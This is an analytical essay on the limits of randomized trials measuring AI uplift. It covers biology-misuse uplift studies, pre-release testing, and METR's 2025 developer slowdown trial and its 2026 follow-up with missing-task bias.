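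Another study of novices from the same period found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. With language models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment was not fully random, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Still, the most likely explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial, which used several of the same models, is that its participants had to get an experiment to work rather than answer hard questions.

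Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of manual skill only partly explained why novices failed in the laboratory. They re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from the Active Site trial. For one core task, the original coding implied that 56 people with access to models had made the right choices at the computer, but only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach. Their success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original coding. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right approach.

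Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the failure to bad advice from the models, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their reasoning is better founded than assuming the old result still holds, because they identified a condition that was missing in 2025 and checked whether it is present now. Another trial would still need to test whether novices with better advice succeed more often.

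### Uplift trials and decisions to release models

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials of tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

A small trial may be enough to justify strengthening safeguards, because finding that a model helps some participants standing in for attackers shows that it can help people. A developer who finds no effect and wants to relax safeguards needs far more evidence, because it must have grounds for thinking that the model would not help anyone who might misuse it. Deaton and Cartwright's argument applies mostly to this second use of a trial.

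Time is a practical obstacle to running uplift trials before a model's release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and released it on 17 November, 22 days later. The laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone lasted eight weeks. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests of the model by itself. For example, the biological and chemical evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) all appear from their titles to test only the model.

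Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way. In a post on METR's website, a researcher who helped run the trial proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run on each model in between. This would work only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release. The trial cost $1.9 million, similar to the cost of building a major biology benchmark, and the researcher considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger barrier than money.

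The proposal depends on a stable relationship between benchmark scores and human uplift across trials. The 2025 results give some reason to doubt this. Models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet the laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. That result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. The researcher takes it as evidence that the risk at the time was lower than benchmarks had suggested, but warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. For instance, 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded an image. The post also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

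### Which remedies answer the critique

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Many described difficulties like those in RAND's 2024 trial. Researchers who study misuse have to rely on students, professionals or other stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. The researchers also have to restrict participants to a few routes to harm, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

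Skill with AI is another complication. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, thought that a complete beginner might gain little from a model but succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that trials measure how well people use AI today, but that safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it a few years after a model's release.

It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI, because a participant can open a chatbot far more easily than a patient in a drug trial can get the drug. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. If AI helps, its use by the control group makes the measured effect too small. But keeping AI away from the control group altogether makes the comparison less realistic as companies build AI into search engines and other everyday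 software.

Many of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected improve the trial without making its result easier to apply elsewhere. Examples include blocking AI tools on the control group's computers and keeping the model version fixed. If the version is fixed, readers then know exactly which model the result is about, but not how the next one would perform. Some interviewees suggested reweighting the data to correct for imbalance or dropout, but not to match a new population. Studying the gradual rollout of a product comes closer to answering Deaton and Cartwright, because the people in the study are the ones who will use it. That could work well for office software, but no company can observe a representative group of attackers this way.

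*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines, and again many concern only the trial itself, such as blinding the graders and monitoring who actually used AI. One that could do harm in safety research is that new claims about AI's effects should meet a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. For a given number of participants, a stricter threshold means missing real effects more often. That trade-off is reasonable when the main worry is exaggerated claims of benefit, but not when it is overlooking a danger. The paper also suggests equivalence testing, which would serve safety better. Researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. If RAND had set that limit at half a point, its 12 scores would not have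 excluded a larger effect.

A few of the guidelines do address Deaton and Cartwright's second argument. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to define the population they want to learn about and to say where the findings should not be applied. Before collecting data, researchers should also write down how they expect AI to affect the outcome, what that effect depends on and how it might fail. Chat logs and interviews can then help test the explanation, as they did in the reanalysis of the Active Site trial. Planned comparisons between beginners and experienced users would supply the subgroup effects that reweighting needs. But by Kelly and colleagues' rule of thumb, detecting a difference in effect between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect, or roughly 600 people for a trial like Active Site's. Researchers would also lack reliable weights,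 because nobody knows how experienced the attackers would be.

Kelly and colleagues also call randomized trials the "gold standard" and random assignment "the only credible method" for estimating the effect of making AI available. Deaton and Cartwright reject this special status for randomized trials, but the two sides have similar views on applying results elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues say that extending a finding to a new context or model is uncertain and requires either another trial or an explicit analysis of whether the effect would carry over.

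## METR's 2025 developer trial and its 2026 follow-up

Unlike RAND's participants, who only played the part of attackers, the software developers METR recruited in 2025 worked on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how long 16 of them spent on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without.

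### Design and result

The projects were open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes. They averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times, and screen recordings gave a similar result.

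The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A positive value means that developers took longer when they could use AI. The raw averages give 34 percent, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

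log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

where Tᵢ is the time task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The estimated change is e^β − 1, or 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Deaton and Cartwright would approve of this step, since it uses prior knowledge of the tasks to correct a chance imbalance.

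METR found the 16 developers through professional networks and outreach, so the confidence interval can't be assumed to apply to other developers. Treating the 16 as a random sample gives a somewhat wider interval, and the original barely excludes zero.

Before the work began, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had shortened them by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

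### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They do not use Deaton and Cartwright's vocabulary, but much of this is a search for support factors. These are the five with evidence behind them:

| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Over-optimism about AI | Developers expected to save time and later believed they had, so they may have used AI where it slowed them down |
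| Familiarity with the work | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well or could do without looking things up |
| Large, complex projects | Developers reported that AI did worse in them, for example by making stray edits elsewhere in the code |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output |
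| Unwritten knowledge | Developers reported that AI did not know, for example, which odd case the code had to handle for compatibility with older versions |

The evidence on familiarity is stronger than the evidence on project size, because the trial included both more and less familiar tasks. But the subgroups were small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison. The evidence on project size comes mostly from what developers said, because METR recruited from large, established projects and could not compare them with small new ones.

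Experience with AI is one of the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as those who had not. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25 percent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had over 100 hours of experience, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speedup for this more experienced group to roughly zero.

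The six unlikely explanations include outdated models and cheating. Most developers used models that were among the best at the time, and cheating turned up in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks without AI.

One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. Denicola's account fits several of the five factors. The AI did not follow the project's conventions even with many examples in neighbouring files, so its work had to be checked constantly. Denicola found it more fun to turn repetitive work into a game with the AI, but doubts that it was faster.

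### What METR concluded and what others reported

Becker and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out that AI speeds up most developers, or that later models would help in the same setting. It also does not rule out gains from using the existing tools better or practicing with them much more. They thought large gains were possible in small new projects and unfamiliar code. Even within the trial, AI appeared to slow down only three-quarters of the developers.

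METR's announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, specified experienced developers working on their own repositories before adding that "AI makes them slower." Others dropped the qualification. A July 2026 headline, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), translates as "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent". The summary below it mentions experienced open-source developers, but the headline presents a result about tools from early 2025 as a general fact about AI. It also misstates the drop in efficiency, because someone who takes 19 percent longer over each task completes about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84).

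Fortune reported a more careful generalization, that AI may offer diminishing returns to skilled workers. This at least gives a reason why the result might apply to other occupations, and it has some support because AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks. But it still needs evidence from those occupations.

### Earlier trials that found gains

Becker and colleagues compare their trial with six earlier experiments that found AI made programmers more productive, including those by Peng and colleagues (2023), Paradis and colleagues (2024) and Cui and colleagues (2025).

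| Trial | Work | Developers | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | A basic web server in JavaScript | Not experts in the code | Time to pass preset tests | 56% less time |
| Paradis | An artificial task at a company | Not experts in the code | Time on a preset task | 21% less time |
| Cui | Ordinary work at three organisations | Experienced, working on familiar code | Amount of work submitted | 26% more output |
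| METR, 2025 | Real tasks in large open-source projects | Experienced, working on familiar code | Time on tasks listed before randomization | 19% more time |

The Peng and Cui trials used older and weaker models than METR's, so better AI cannot explain their larger gains. In Peng's case, the task is a likelier reason. Participants wrote a basic web server, which required no knowledge of a project's history, and the models' training data probably contained many examples.

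Cui's trial differs from METR's in its outcome measure, but not in familiarity. A developer can submit more pieces of work by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but a researcher who measured productivity in lines of code might have reported a gain, even though developers took longer with AI. The choice of measure is a problem throughout this research. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) count 187 measures related to developer productivity, of which a typical study uses only five.

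In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI produces gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse in mature projects. The trials by Peng and METR fit this pattern, but Michels and colleagues acknowledge that no study they reviewed was designed to test it. Such a test would give similar developers both kinds of work, with the same tools and measure of success.

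### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
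|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that AI saved time. Michels and colleagues misread them, writing that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". Their table lists the first result as −19 percent, labelled a slowdown, and the second as −18 percent, which makes a change from slowdown to speedup look like a replication. Other readers overstated the saving. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost, although both of the follow-up's intervals include zero.

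The change between the two trials is clearer than either follow-up estimate alone. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 for the original group and 0.82 for the members who returned, a drop of 31 percent. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of about 5 to 50 percent. This calculation is not METR's, and it does not isolate the effect of better tools, because six of the original developers did not return and those who did worked on different tasks for lower pay.

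### Developers and tasks that went missing

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

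Developers chose which tasks to submit before the coin toss, so holding some back changed which tasks the average describes but left the comparison fair for those submitted. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. This is more damaging because such dropout after assignment undoes randomization. If developers abandoned the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would look less useful than it is.

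METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates because the missing developers and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. Expectations are weak evidence on their own. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down on average, yet 69 percent of them kept using Cursor afterwards. But their forecasts helped to rank the tasks, and there was no slowdown on those where they had expected to save at least a third of the time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data and found a 12 percent saving on tasks where developers had expected to gain at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown.

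METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to agree to work without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR judges that rising expectations of AI contributed more to the refusals than the pay cut did. But pay and tools changed together, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how useful AI had become. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, nevertheless cites developers' reluctance to work without AI as a sign of large gains.

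An example with invented shares shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 4 percent, and measure the withheld share by how long the work would take without AI. The average change across all tasks would then be:

| Withheld share of all work | If AI halves the time for withheld tasks | If AI cuts it by 12% | If AI adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.6% | −4.8% | −2.6% |
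| 30% | −17.8% | −6.4% | +0.2% |
| 50% | −27% | −8% | +3% |

Reweighting cannot show which column is right, because the trial has no times for tasks that nobody submitted. The share of work that developers withheld is also unknown. METR's figure of 30 to 50 percent is the proportion of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and the proportion of work they withheld could be much smaller. In an exploratory calculation, TFD assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of the observed range. This gives a saving of 20 percent, which TFD does not present as a best guess.

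### Results that expire

Even a perfect estimate from early 2025 would describe tools that few developers still use. Most of the tasks in the first trial date from February and March 2025, when Claude Code, an AI agent that can carry out programming tasks by itself, had only just appeared as a preview. Platformer later asked how much METR's numbers would change with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The trial could not show this because every task used tools from the same few months.

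The problem is common. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the development research organisation CGD, examines 741 trials involving AI in an economics registry and finds that they run for 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models to appear. It suggests adding a third group to some trials, which would use a cheaper model that a government could afford to offer widely. That would show whether the result depends on having the best model, but not what effect the next model will have.

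METR's five factors will probably change at different rates. The tools may have become much more reliable since 2025. Maintainers still know their projects well when a new model comes out, though a better model may make that knowledge less of an advantage. Someone applying the 2025 result today would learn more by checking each factor than by assuming the 19 percent slowdown still holds.

The way developers work has changed too. In an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, METR (2026) found larger estimated time savings among people who ran several agents at once. The 2025 trial largely had developers work on one task at a time, so it may understate how much AI can help people who run several agents. In the follow-up, some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they did other work while the agent was busy.

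### Other ways to measure productivity

One of METR's six proposed alternatives is a shorter, more intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept tasks without AI. It would cost more per hour, and the expense will grow as unaided work takes longer relative to work with AI. Another is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding any but bring back the artificial conditions of Peng's trial. A third is to test AI agents working alone, which doesn't require a control group, but the scores are hard to convert into a change in human productivity.

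Questionnaires are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for quick extras they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how far developers had overestimated AI in 2025. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be far from typical.

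Observational studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. In the transcript analysis, a language model made that estimate, and the resulting time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help.

Kwa starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose to 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times what it was. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. To allow for wordier code, Kwa borrows a factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial, which lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa rightly calls that factor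 "sketchy", because it comes from ten open-source developers using much older models.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software either. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. METR's trials measured the time developers spent on their tasks, including changes after review, but not the time reviewers spent.

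METR's remaining option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer withhold only the tasks that suit AI best, but those who dislike giving up AI for half their work would be even less willing to give it up altogether. Differences in skill between developers would also make the estimate less precise.

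Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that randomized people and avoided most refusals of this kind by recruiting social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14 percent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers, perhaps because papers take longer than six months to write. The result applies to people who had not adopted agents by March 2026, who may benefit less than those who chose to start earlier. This group is also shrinking, since regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed rose from 20 to 40 percent between March and October.
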